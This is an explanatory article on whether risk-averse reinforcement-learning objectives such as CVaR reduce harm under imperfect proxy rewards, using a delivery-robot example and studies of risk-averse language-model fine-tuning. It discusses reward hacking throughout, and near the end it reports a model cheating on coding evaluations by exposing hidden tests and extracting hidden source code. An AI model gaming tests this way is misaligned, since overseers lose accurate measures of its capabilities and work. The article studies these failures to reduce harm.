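# When risk aversion over an imperfect reward reduces harm

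## Risk-averse objectives and imperfect rewards

In reinforcement learning, designers write or train a reward function that scores each step taken by a computer program, called the agent. An algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The reward rarely covers everything the designers care about, so an algorithm that searches hard enough can find behaviour that scores well but does damage. One proposed remedy is risk aversion, in which the agent gives extra weight to low-scoring cases rather than maximising the average score, in the hope that the damage occurs in those cases. Whether it does depends on the system, as the example of a delivery robot shows.

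### A robot that pays too little for collisions

The robot carries parcels across a town. A *state* describes its situation at one moment: where it is, how fast it is going, who is in the way. An *action* is what it does next, such as braking or turning left. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. Following the policy from depot to doorstep produces one run, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over that run. (Many papers discount later rewards; the robot's trips are short enough to ignore this.)

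The designers give 20 points for a delivery, subtract 1 point for every minute and subtract 2 points for every collision with a pedestrian. The algorithm optimises this *proxy reward*. If the designers had thought harder, they would have subtracted 40 points for a collision. The reward function with that larger penalty is the *true reward*. It scores behaviour as the designers intend, but they usually do not have it during training. *Harm* is damage that counts under the true reward and that the proxy omits or penalises too lightly, which in this example means hitting pedestrians. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls the difference between the two rewards at a single step the reward gap. For a collision, the gap is 38 points.

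Reward values like these appear in published work. The driving reward in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 10 points for reaching the target and subtracts 5 for a collision, with smaller bonuses for progress and speed. If we ignore the bonuses and assume that a crash ends the trip, a car that crashes on two trips in three averages zero, the same as a car that never drives. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use break-even points like this one as the third of eight sanity checks on a reward function. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the reward functions failed the first three checks.

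Now suppose the robot learns to push through a group of pedestrians where it used to wait four minutes. It gains 4 points for the time saved and loses 2 for the bump, so the proxy return rises by 2 while the true return falls by 36. Behaviour that raises the proxy return while lowering the true return is *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders by expected return. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds a comparison with an ordinary base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieves.

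Giving part of a reward the wrong weight does not always cause harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated environments. Some were misweighted, meaning that they captured the right concerns but gave them the wrong relative weights. In the traffic simulation, underweighting lane changes produced policies with a lower true reward, but underweighting acceleration did not. They also found that more capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, so a proxy that is harmless with a weak agent may cause harm with a stronger one.

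### Scoring a policy by its bad runs

The robot can take two routes. One crosses a lift bridge, where there are no pedestrians but where boats sometimes hold it up. Ten runs over the bridge give these proxy returns:

15, 14, 14, 14, 13, 14, 13, 15, 4, 2

The other route goes through a crowded courtyard. It always takes eight minutes, and the robot hits someone on three runs in ten, so the return is 12 on seven runs and 10 on the other three.

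*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write it for a return $Z$ as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du,$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)$ is the $u$-quantile, the smallest value such that at least a fraction $u$ of runs score that much or less. With α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the ten bridge runs consists of the 2 and the 4, so the CVaR is 3. The mean is 11.8. The difference of 8.8 is the *tail shortfall*, the part that a CVaR objective penalises. At α = 1 the CVaR equals the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the single worst return, so a smaller α is more risk-averse.

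Two details can cause mistakes when this is computed from logs. The first is how to count runs at the cutoff. A level of 0.25 covers two and a half runs, so the third-worst run counts at half weight: (2 + 4 + 6.5) / 2.5 = 5. A common shortcut averages every return at or below the quantile, and Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use this definition in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Here it gives 8, because it counts both 13s in full. The two formulas agree when returns vary continuously, and also when the runs at or below the quantile make up exactly the fraction α, as they do here at α = 0.2. The second detail is that α can have a different meaning. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) measures costs and uses α for the share of cases left out, so α = 0.95 there means the worst 5 per cent.

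*Worst-case* or max-min choice looks at the single worst possibility and nothing else:

$$\max_\pi \min_\omega Z^\pi(\omega),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\omega$ ranges over the runs that could happen. The minimum can also range over models of the world, or over candidate reward functions, and these are very different kinds of caution.

The *entropic risk measure* keeps every run in the sum but weights the bad ones exponentially:

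$$\rho_\beta(Z)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta Z}\right],\qquad \beta>0.$$

This approaches the mean as β approaches 0, and moves towards the worst run as β grows. Sign conventions for β differ between papers, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so it helps to check which sign means risk aversion before copying a setting.

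| Score | Bridge | Courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy return | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropic, β = 0.2 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| Worst case | 2 | 10 |
| Collisions in ten runs | 0 | 3 |
| Mean true return | 11.8 | 0.0 |

The bridge has the higher mean, but the courtyard does better on every risk-averse score, even with mild aversion (α = 0.8 or β = 0.04). The robot that maximises CVaR therefore takes the courtyard and hits someone on three trips in ten. It calculates correctly, but it avoids waiting for boats because that is what the proxy penalises.

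The proxy and the true reward rank the two routes the same way in expectation, so the pair is unhackable on these two policies by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, and "reward hacking" is arguably the wrong name for this. A risk-neutral robot would have taken the bridge and hurt nobody, and the conflict appears only when the objective is risk-averse.

The Guarded Maze, a test environment from Greenberg and colleagues, has the same structure but a better result. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The short path has the better mean but the long path has the better CVaR, so a risk-averse agent takes the long path, as intended. This works because the reward includes the full loss to the guard. If the designers had left that loss out, the short path would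 have both the better mean and the better CVaR, even with the guard there.

### Three things that can vary

People who call an agent "risk-averse" may mean that it is cautious about different things. *Outcome uncertainty* is chance in the world, which makes the same policy yield different returns on different runs because the bridge is sometimes up. *Reward uncertainty* is not knowing which reward function is right. The robot's designers might be unsure whether the penalty for a collision should be 2, 10 or 40 points. *Data support* means the states and actions that occur in the policy's training data. The robot's logs might hold thousands of courtyard trips but only two trips through a service tunnel, both fast.

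Researchers often call the first kind aleatoric and group the other two as epistemic, meaning they come from ignorance. These labels are unreliable. *R2L* (2025) uses "risk" for variability from either source, while Greenberg and colleagues call the environment's conditions epistemic and the agent's own actions aleatoric. It is safer to check what the algorithm varies when it computes its score.

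The version of the robot in the table maximises CVaR over its logged runs. It is cautious about outcomes but assumes that the collision penalty of 2 points is correct, and it picks the courtyard. A second version averages over runs but uses the worst of the three candidate penalties. The courtyard then scores 12 minus 0.3 collisions times 40 points, which is 0. The bridge scores 11.8 whatever the penalty, so this robot takes the bridge. The occasional long wait there matters only through its effect on the average. A third version lowers the estimated value of any route with few logged trips, which is known as pessimism in learning from fixed data. It avoids the tunnel but doesn't mark down the courtyard, which has many logged trips.

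Published methods divide in the same way. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the probabilities of moving between states as unknown and the rewards as known. They average over runs within each candidate model of the world and apply the risk measure only across models. A robot using this method would be risk-neutral about a drawbridge known to go up on one trip in five, but cautious about one whose schedule is unknown.

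*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) combines caution about uncertain outcomes with caution about sparse data. The method trains several models of the environment on a fixed data set and applies one risk measure to their pooled predictions. In the simplest case, with Gaussian models, the variance of the predicted value is proportional to $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2$, where $\sigma_A$ measures randomness in the environment and $\sigma_E$ measures disagreement among the models, so one penalty covers both. The analysis assumes the reward function is known. In practice the method learns it from the data too, but that would not help the robot's designers, because a model fitted to records in which every collision loses 2 points will learn the same 2-point penalty.

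Most standard risk measures, including CVaR and the entropic measure, are what Benyamine and colleagues call law-invariant, meaning that the score depends only on the probability distribution of the input variable. If that variable is the proxy return, two policies with the same distribution of proxy returns get the same score, regardless of what happened during the trips. For example, an eight-minute trip with one collision and a ten-minute trip on which the robot waited two minutes for a pedestrian to pass both return 10 points, so no choice of α or β can give them different scores.

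### CVaR as play against an adversary

A well-known result seems to promise more. CVaR equals the expected return when an imagined adversary may change the probabilities of events, within a budget. Godbout and Durand give it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le \xi\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1.$$

The weight $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each run. Each of the ten bridge runs has probability 0.1, and α = 0.2 lets the adversary multiply any of these probabilities by up to 5. The adversary lowers the expected return most by raising the probabilities of the two worst runs to 0.5 each, which leaves the other eight with probability 0. The expected return becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which equals the CVaR computed earlier. At α = 0.1 the adversary can make a one-in-ten event certain, as it does in the worked example of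 *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021).

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that the equality also holds when the adversary acts step by step, multiplying the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The product of its multipliers along any run may not exceed 1/α, so it cannot make the worst happen at every step. On this reading, an agent that maximises CVaR is also robust to a bounded error in its model of the world. For the entropic measure, the adversary has no hard cap but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance between the altered distribution and the original one. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

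A robot that is safe against this adversary may still be unsafe, because the adversary can change how likely events are but not how they are scored. In Chow and colleagues' result, the cost function is the same on both sides of the equation. On the courtyard route at α = 0.2, the adversary puts all its weight on runs in which the robot hits someone. The score falls from 11.4 to 10, because each of those runs lost only 2 points. Shrinking α further does not lower the score, because 10 is already the minimum, and no budget lets the adversary raise the collision penalty from 2 points to 40.

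Godbout and Durand note another consequence of the multiplication, which is that the adversary can affect only events that already have a nonzero probability. If children never run out from behind parked vans in the robot's simulator, the adversary can't make them do so, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The same equivalence would help the designers if collisions happened to lower the proxy return substantially for some other reason. Suppose the robot had to stand still for 15 minutes after every bump. A courtyard run with a collision would then return −5, the CVaR of the courtyard at α = 0.2 would also be −5, and the cautious robot would take the bridge. The proxy's penalty for a collision would still be wrong, but the harmful runs would be the ones with low proxy returns.

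How a risk measure is applied affects how far the result carries over to a real planner. It can apply to the total return of a run, as it does here, or again at every step to the remaining return. Applying it to the total may let the agent pass through dangerous states as long as the total return stays acceptable, while applying it at every step tends to make the agent more cautious, sometimes too cautious. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat these as separate modelling decisions, and neither alters the reward.

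The other choice is the planning algorithm. Chow and colleagues proposed a method that works backwards through the steps and tracks how much of the adversary's budget remains. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which this method selects an action with an estimated CVaR of 100 and an actual CVaR of 0. Godbout and Durand trace the failure to inconsistent demands on the adversary at different steps, and recommend training a policy for one chosen risk level rather than a single policy for all levels. Anyone who uses the method should at least simulate the finished policy and compute its CVaR from the returns.

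### Questions to settle before using risk aversion

For a given system, the decision comes down to these questions:

1. When the system does harm, is the proxy return of that run low compared with other runs?
2. If the designers doubt the reward function, can they write down several candidates, at least one of which prices the harm properly?
3. If they learned the reward from data, do separately trained reward models disagree in the places where they are wrong?
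4. Does caution about thin data keep the policy where the data are, and is the behaviour in those data safe?
5. Is there an acceptable reference policy on which the proxy tracks the true reward, and how far from it can a new policy go?
6. How risk-averse should the agent be, and what would show in operation that the caution is making things worse?

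## Checking whether harm falls in the low-return outcomes

The first question on that list is whether the runs in which a system does harm also have low proxy returns. Anyone with logs from one policy can check this, and it is a sensible place to start, but the answer can't settle whether risk aversion will help. A risk-averse objective reduces harm by making the algorithm choose a different policy, and logs from the old policy contain nothing about the new one. Designers need to know whether the policies they would get with risk aversion do less harm than the policy they would get without it.

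### Why shortfall falls and harm may not

The following derivation does not come from a published source, but it needs only a few lines of algebra. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the mean proxy return of a policy $\pi$, and let $S(\pi)$ be its tail shortfall at some fixed level α, so that $S(\pi)=\mu(\pi)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)$. A risk-averse objective can then take the form

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\mu(\pi)-\lambda S(\pi),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

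With λ = 0 the agent maximises the mean, and with λ = 1 it maximises CVaR. For values in between, the agent will give up as much as λ points of mean return to remove one point of shortfall.

Take two values with $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy at $\lambda_1$, with mean $\mu_1$ and shortfall $S_1$, and let $\pi_2$ be the best policy at $\lambda_2$, with mean $\mu_2$ and shortfall $S_2$. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own λ:

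$$\mu_1-\lambda_1S_1\ \ge\ \mu_2-\lambda_1S_2,\qquad \mu_2-\lambda_2S_2\ \ge\ \mu_1-\lambda_2S_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the means and leaves

$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(S_1-S_2)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Since $\lambda_2$ is larger than $\lambda_1$, $S_2$ cannot exceed $S_1$, so raising $\lambda$ never raises the shortfall of the chosen policy. It never raises the mean either, because the left-hand inequality gives $\mu_1-\mu_2\ge\lambda_1(S_1-S_2)\ge 0$.

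This algebra does not include harm. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the algorithm moves through a series of policies with less and less shortfall. Harm falls only if the policies in that series with less shortfall also do less harm. This needs checking only for the policies that are best for some value of λ, usually a small number, because the algorithm never chooses the others.

Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also compares two rankings of the same policies, and its strictness depends on which policies are included. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward avoids hacking in a narrower sense, where the set contains only the optimised policy and a reference policy. The shortfall condition is similarly narrow because it covers only policies that the algorithm might select.

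The proof works for any penalty that assigns a number to each policy, including the standard deviation of the return, not just CVaR. But it assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy at each λ, which real training rarely does. If a policy trained with λ = 0.5 has more shortfall than one trained with λ = 0.1, then training missed the best policy for at least one of those values, or there were too few test runs to measure the tail.

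The proof also assumes that α stays fixed. Many experimenters instead maximise CVaR directly and vary α, so the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a policy called Brittle returns 10 in 95 per cent of runs and −20 in the rest, while one called Uneven returns 5 or 15 with equal probability. Brittle has the higher CVaR at α = 0.5 (7 against 5), but Uneven has the higher CVaR at α = 0.1 (5 against −5). An agent that becomes more risk-averse by lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore switches from Brittle to Uneven, and its shortfall at α = 0.5 rises from 1.5 to 5.

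### Two pairs of policies that look alike to the proxy

The four policies in this table show how the same change in the objective can remove harm or cause it. The CVaR level is α = 10 per cent throughout.

| Policy | Proxy return | Mean | CVaR | Shortfall | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 in 90% of runs, −20 in 10% | 7 | −20 | 27 | 10 |
| Careful | always 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
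| Honest | 10 in 90% of runs, −5 in 10% | 8.5 | −5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Exploit | always 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

Fast does 100 units of harm in each of its bad runs and none in the others, an average of 10 per run. Between Fast and Careful, an agent that maximises the mean picks Fast, whose mean return is 7 compared with 6 for Careful. An agent that maximises CVaR picks Careful and avoids the harm. This is the kind of case that people who propose risk aversion have in mind. The proxy gives too little weight to the harm, but the harmful runs still have low enough proxy returns to count as bad runs.

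Honest sometimes gets a low return by chance, but it never causes harm. Exploit does 20 units of harm in every run, and the proxy omits all of it. The agent that maximises the mean proxy return picks Honest, which averages 8.5 against 8 for Exploit. The agent that maximises CVaR picks Exploit, so adding risk aversion raises the expected harm from 0 to 20.

A designer who sees only proxy returns cannot tell which of these situations they are in. In both pairs, risk aversion replaces a policy that has an occasional bad run with a perfectly steady one that has a slightly lower mean return. The switch also happens at the same value of λ, which is the loss in mean return divided by the reduction in shortfall. This is 1/27 for Fast and Careful, and 0.5/13.5 = 1/27 for Honest and Exploit.

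The delivery robot's choice between the bridge and the courtyard has the same structure as Honest and Exploit. At α = 0.2, the shortfall is 1.4 for the courtyard and 8.8 for the bridge, so the robot switches to the courtyard once λ passes about 0.05. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns reward for coverage and learns to hover near its users while its battery runs dangerously low. This example might work the same way. If hovering gives steadier coverage than flying around, a penalty on shortfall makes hovering more attractive.

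In Fast's logs, all the harm falls in the worst tenth of runs, but whether CVaR reduces harm also depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose there is also a policy called Grind, which always returns 6.5 and does 15 units of harm in every run. Grind beats Careful on both the mean and CVaR, so the risk-averse agent moves from Fast to Grind. Expected harm rises from 10 to 15, even though harm and low return are still perfectly correlated within Fast's runs.

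Someone reading the logs could also wrongly reject risk aversion. If Fast did its harm in the runs that return 10, its logs would make risk aversion look useless or counterproductive. But an agent maximising CVaR would still switch to Careful if that were the only alternative, and because Careful is harmless, the switch would eliminate the harm.

Harm can also be unrelated to how the runs turn out. Say the robot has an oil leak that does 40 units of harm on one trip in twenty, whichever policy it follows and however the trip goes. Leaving aside the harm from crashes, expected harm is 2 under both Fast and Careful, so risk aversion lowers mean return by a point without reducing the harm from the leak. For risk aversion to leave expected harm unchanged, expected harm has to be the same under every policy the agent might choose. It isn't enough for harm to be independent of return within each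 policy. Exploit's harm and return are both constant, so they are trivially independent, but switching to Exploit still increases harm a lot.

### Plotting harm against shortfall

The condition suggests a direct test.

1. Fix α and choose several values of λ between 0 and 1. Include some small ones, such as 0.01 and 0.03. In the examples above the agent changes policy at about 0.037, so a test that used only 0, 0.5 and 1 would miss where the change happened.
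2. Train a policy at each value from the same starting point and with the same budget, using more than one random seed.
3. Run all the finished policies in the same situations and compute the mean, CVaR and shortfall of each. Shortfall should fall as λ rises. If it doesn't, sort out the training before drawing any conclusions about harm.
4. Score the same runs for harm, using a measure that played no part in the reward.
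5. Plot one point per policy, with shortfall on the horizontal axis and average harm on the vertical axis.

How many runs this takes depends mainly on the choice of α.

If the points slope upwards to the right, policies with less shortfall do less harm, and risk aversion helps. If they slope downwards, risk aversion increases harm. If they are flat, risk aversion lowers mean return without reducing harm. The slope might also change direction. For example, mild risk aversion could make the robot slow down at crossings, which prevents collisions with little loss of return, while strong risk aversion sends it through the courtyard. In that case a moderate λ is better than either extreme, and comparing only λ = 0 and λ = 1 would be misleading.

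Measuring harm is the hard part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. For the robot, that might mean counting collisions from a contact sensor or video, and for a language model, it might mean using human raters. If the measure misses the same harms as the reward, as a second toxicity classifier trained on the same labels would, the plot can slope the right way while real harm goes up. Averages can also hide rare disasters, so designers who worry mainly about those should also plot the worst harm, or the average harm in the most harmful runs.

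Training a separate policy for every λ takes a lot of compute, but a team can get an early warning by measuring shortfall and harm in policies it already has, such as old versions, training checkpoints and hand-written baselines. If the policies with the smallest shortfall are also the most harmful, the full test is worth running before anyone deploys a risk-averse version. This check can't replace the full test, because the algorithm might not choose any of those policies.

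### Training language models on their worst outputs

The best evidence in favour of risk aversion comes from attempts to make language models less toxic. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores a language model's responses and training pushes up the average score. The objective also penalises moving away from a reference policy, here the model before this stage of training.

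In their version, the model completes a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each completion. Early in training, the algorithm learns from the whole batch so that the model sees plenty of successful completions. It then uses a shrinking share of the batch until it learns only from the lowest-scoring fraction α. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, on three tasks: finishing film reviews in a positive tone, continuing comments from Wikipedia discussion pages without toxicity, and continuing prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, those that scored worst before the model added anything. Higher scores are better.

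| Task | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment) | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments (non-toxicity) | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (non-toxicity) | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation across three training seeds (standard deviations below 0.08). The film-review gain is less certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. On the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the film-review score improved from −1.51 to −1.11, but only one seed was run.

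These results fit the pattern of Fast and Careful, as the experiment's design made likely. The reward is a classifier's score for toxicity or sentiment, so a toxic completion has a low return almost by definition. The Guarded Maze of Greenberg and colleagues works for the same reason. The experiment shows that CVaR training can raise the lowest returns when the reward already includes the harm. It is much weaker evidence about harm that the reward leaves out, because the same classifiers supplied both the reward and the test scores.

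In one of the published samples, the prompt is the start of a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off as it reaches the acting. The risk-averse model continues that the acting was fantastic and that the writer would watch the film over and over. The sentiment classifier gives this continuation 0.69, against −1.50 for the one from ordinary RLHF. The continuation is more positive, but it makes little sense as the rest of that review, and a classifier might miss this. Chaudhary and colleagues did check for cruder ways of raising the score, and found that the model wasn't cutting its answers short or repeating one cheerful word.

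They also report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of ordinary text. It is closer to an outside measure, although it tracks fluency and not harm. On the film reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4 with the risk-averse version. When they reduced α from 0.4 to 0.2 with the other settings fixed, the reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. So more risk aversion improved the score but worsened a quality that the reward didn't measure. The decline was small here, but a designer should plot harm in the same way.

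Another result doesn't fit the derivation, which implies that the mean should never rise with λ. The risk-averse model did better than the ordinary one on all prompts, including the easy ones. Either ordinary training had stopped short of its optimum, or the risk-averse model scored higher by moving further from the reference policy, which the reported scores don't penalize. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better training on hard examples, which a team could get without a risk-averse objective.

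*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) came closer to the full test. Liu, Wu and colleagues used the method of Chaudhary and colleagues to train separate policies at five values of α, then measured each policy's CVaR at several levels. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. On the Safe-RLHF benchmark, a model scores responses for harmfulness across 19 categories. On RealToxicityPrompts, the score is the negative of the toxicity probability. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

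| α in training | Safe-RLHF, worst 20% | Safe-RLHF, worst 80% | RealToxicity, worst 20% | RealToxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 | −0.126 | −0.082 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | −0.174 | −0.083 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 | −0.238 | −0.084 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

The worst 80 per cent of responses score about the same at every training level α, while the worst 20 per cent improve much more. On RealToxicityPrompts, the average toxicity probability in the worst fifth falls from 0.29 to about 0.11. The gap between the two groups' scores, a rough stand-in for shortfall, mostly narrows as α gets smaller. On film reviews, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the score for the worst 20 per cent from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowers the score for the worst 80 per cent from 0.89 to 0.79. The standard deviations are around 0.25, so these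 figures are only suggestive.

All of these numbers come from the reward models. Liu and colleagues also had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. Its ratings also indicated that training had made the model safer. On Safe-RLHF, the untrained model never won a comparison against their new risk-averse model. But these comparisons were between different methods at the same α, and they didn't include plain RLHF. They also didn't compare a policy trained at α = 0.9 with one trained at α = 0.1. The harm-against-shortfall plot requires an outside measure of safety across the sweep of risk levels, and no published comparison provides this.

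Their main contribution could make the plot cheaper. They trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can adjust its risk aversion after training. The method rests on another way of writing CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(\eta-Z)_+$ is the amount by which a return falls below the threshold η, or zero if it doesn't. For the robot's bridge at α = 0.2, setting η = 4 works. Only the run that returned 2 falls below it, by 2 points, which averages 0.2 over the ten runs. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1, and 4 − 1 = 3, the same CVaR as before. A small network learns the right threshold for each prompt and each α. Responses above the threshold all count the same, and the loss for falling below it is multiplied by 1/α.

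The adjustable model scored almost as well as policies trained for one level, with about 1 per cent more parameters and 8 per cent more training time. A team could train one such model, run it at many settings and audit the outputs at each. The settings change α, not λ, so the guarantee about shortfall doesn't carry over, and the team should measure shortfall at every setting. For the audit, Liu and colleagues suggest that people score several responses to each prompt and researchers average the worst scores. They acknowledge that their reward models are imperfect and that training against one may lead to reward hacking.

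Very rare harm makes both training and testing harder, because an ordinary sample of outputs may contain no harmful ones. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-reward outputs more often, so that the model trains on more of its rare failures. This uses compute more efficiently, but it relies even more on the assumption that the harmful outputs are the ones with low reward.

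### Harmful policies that score well

Some systems do harm while scoring well. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards in 2022, and five of them led to policies with a lower true reward. Four of the nine were misweighted, like the robot's collision penalty, and only one of those lowered the true reward. Another four measured a concern in the wrong way, for example by using average speed to stand for short journeys, and three of those lowered it. The ninth monitored traffic only near a junction, and it lowered the true reward too.

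In the clearest example, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favours short journeys, while the proxy favours high average speed. Small models learned to merge with little disturbance to the other traffic, but larger models learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Cars on the motorway greatly outnumber those waiting, so stopping raises the average speed even though the stopped cars never finish their journeys.

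In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour changed abruptly and qualitatively past a certain model size, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Because of it, a test on a small model can miss harm that appears in a bigger one. A more capable agent has more policies to choose from, and one of the new ones may replace a harmless policy as the best at some λ. The old plot has no point for that new policy, so designers need to repeat the test whenever the agent becomes substantially more capable.

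The same experiments provide evidence that correlation within one policy's runs is not enough. For each model size, the researchers took one version from early in training and the version with the highest proxy reward, ran each 30 times, and computed the correlation between proxy and true reward. The correlation was lower in the second version but usually still strongly positive, even though reward hacking had occurred. It was negative for only one of the proxies they examined, which replaced journey time with speed. A designer looking at those 30 runs would usually have seen that runs with lower proxy reward tended to have lower true reward, and might have concluded that CVaR was safe to use.

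None of these agents was risk-averse, so the experiments can't show what a penalty on shortfall would have done. Still, some of the harmful policies look like ones a cautious agent would prefer. In an epidemic simulation, the larger model imposed social restrictions well before hospitals filled up. This kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political damage from restricting people who could see no sign of an outbreak. In a simulation of diabetes care, the larger model reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, but the proxy left out the patient's bills. Acting early and treating heavily are good ways to avoid a proxy's worst outcomes. If they had that effect here, more risk aversion would have pushed the agents further in the same direction.

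Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing each one's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested scored under 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50. Such a detector can flag a policy that behaves oddly, but it isn't a substitute for measuring harm.

A more recent case involves a much more capable system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an evaluation of it in June. The main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits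 a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. If cheating counts as success, the estimate goes above 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

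Whether risk aversion discourages cheating depends on where the cheating runs fall in the return distribution. If an automatic grader checks only whether the tests pass, a successful cheat gets full marks, which puts it far from the low-return tail, while some honest attempts that failed fall in that tail. METR measured an evaluation score, not a training reward, so its post doesn't show that any training process rewarded cheating. But developers do train models on coding tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, and a short calculation shows that CVaR can do little about cheating in that setting.

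Suppose a run returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the policy passes with probability p. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right).$$

A policy that passes 95 per cent of the time has a CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.1, and one that passes 90 per cent of the time or less has a CVaR of zero. CVaR never falls as the pass rate p rises, and neither does any mixture of CVaR with the mean. So if cheating raises the pass rate on each task, no choice of α or λ will make the honest policy score higher. At most, risk aversion can produce a tie at zero. With partial credit, risk aversion could do worse, as it does with Exploit, because a cheat that works every time avoids the occasional bad result of an honest attempt. Rare, very large errors in the proxy can also put harmful behaviour among the high scores, although the remedy for those is more a matter of staying close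 to a reference policy.

METR's usual scoring rule, which counts detected cheating as failure, points to a better fix. It moves those runs from the top of the return distribution to the bottom, so an agent that maximises the mean has a reason to avoid them, and a risk-averse agent may have a stronger one. The improvement comes from correcting the reward and covers only cheating that the grader detects.

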